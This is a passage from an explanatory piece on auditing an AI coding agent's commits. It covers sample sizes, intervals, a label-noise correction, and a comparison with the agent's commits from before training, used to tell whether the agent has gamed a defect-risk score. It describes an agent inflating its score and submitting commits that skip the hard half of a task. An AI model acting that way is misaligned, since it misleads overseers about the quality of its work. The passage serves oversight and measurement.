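standard error  = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) = 1.6 points
95% interval    = 12% ± 3.2 points = 8.8% to 15.2%
gap             = 12% − 5% = 7 points (3.8 to 10.2)
```

The low-scoring commits would then contain about 960 defective ones, more than twice as many as the score implied.

Inspectors make mistakes too. The team can estimate how often by mixing in commits whose status it already knows. If the inspectors miss 30% of defective commits and wrongly flag 2% of clean ones, the label-noise formula gives a true rate of (0.12 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.02), or 14.7%, which makes the gap almost 10 points.

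A gap doesn't prove that the agent has gamed the score, since the model's predictions for its commits may have been wrong from the start. To tell, the team needs the same audit of commits from the agent as it was before training, with similar tasks and scores. If inspectors judged 24 of those 400 commits (6%) defective, the rate has doubled to 12% at the same predicted risk. The 6-point difference has a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

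At half an hour per commit, each audit of 400 commits takes 200 hours of skilled work. An AI reviewer could do much of it if it doesn't share the agent's blind spots. The inspectors should also compare each commit with the original request, because a commit that skips the difficult half of a task may contain no defect.

Audits of this size can't detect a change in severe failures. Among the safer half of diffs in Meta's 2023 test data, about one in 2,600 caused an incident, so a sample of 400 would usually contain none. For ordinary defects, though, a monthly audit produces results within weeks, while the labels for the same commits may take most of a year.
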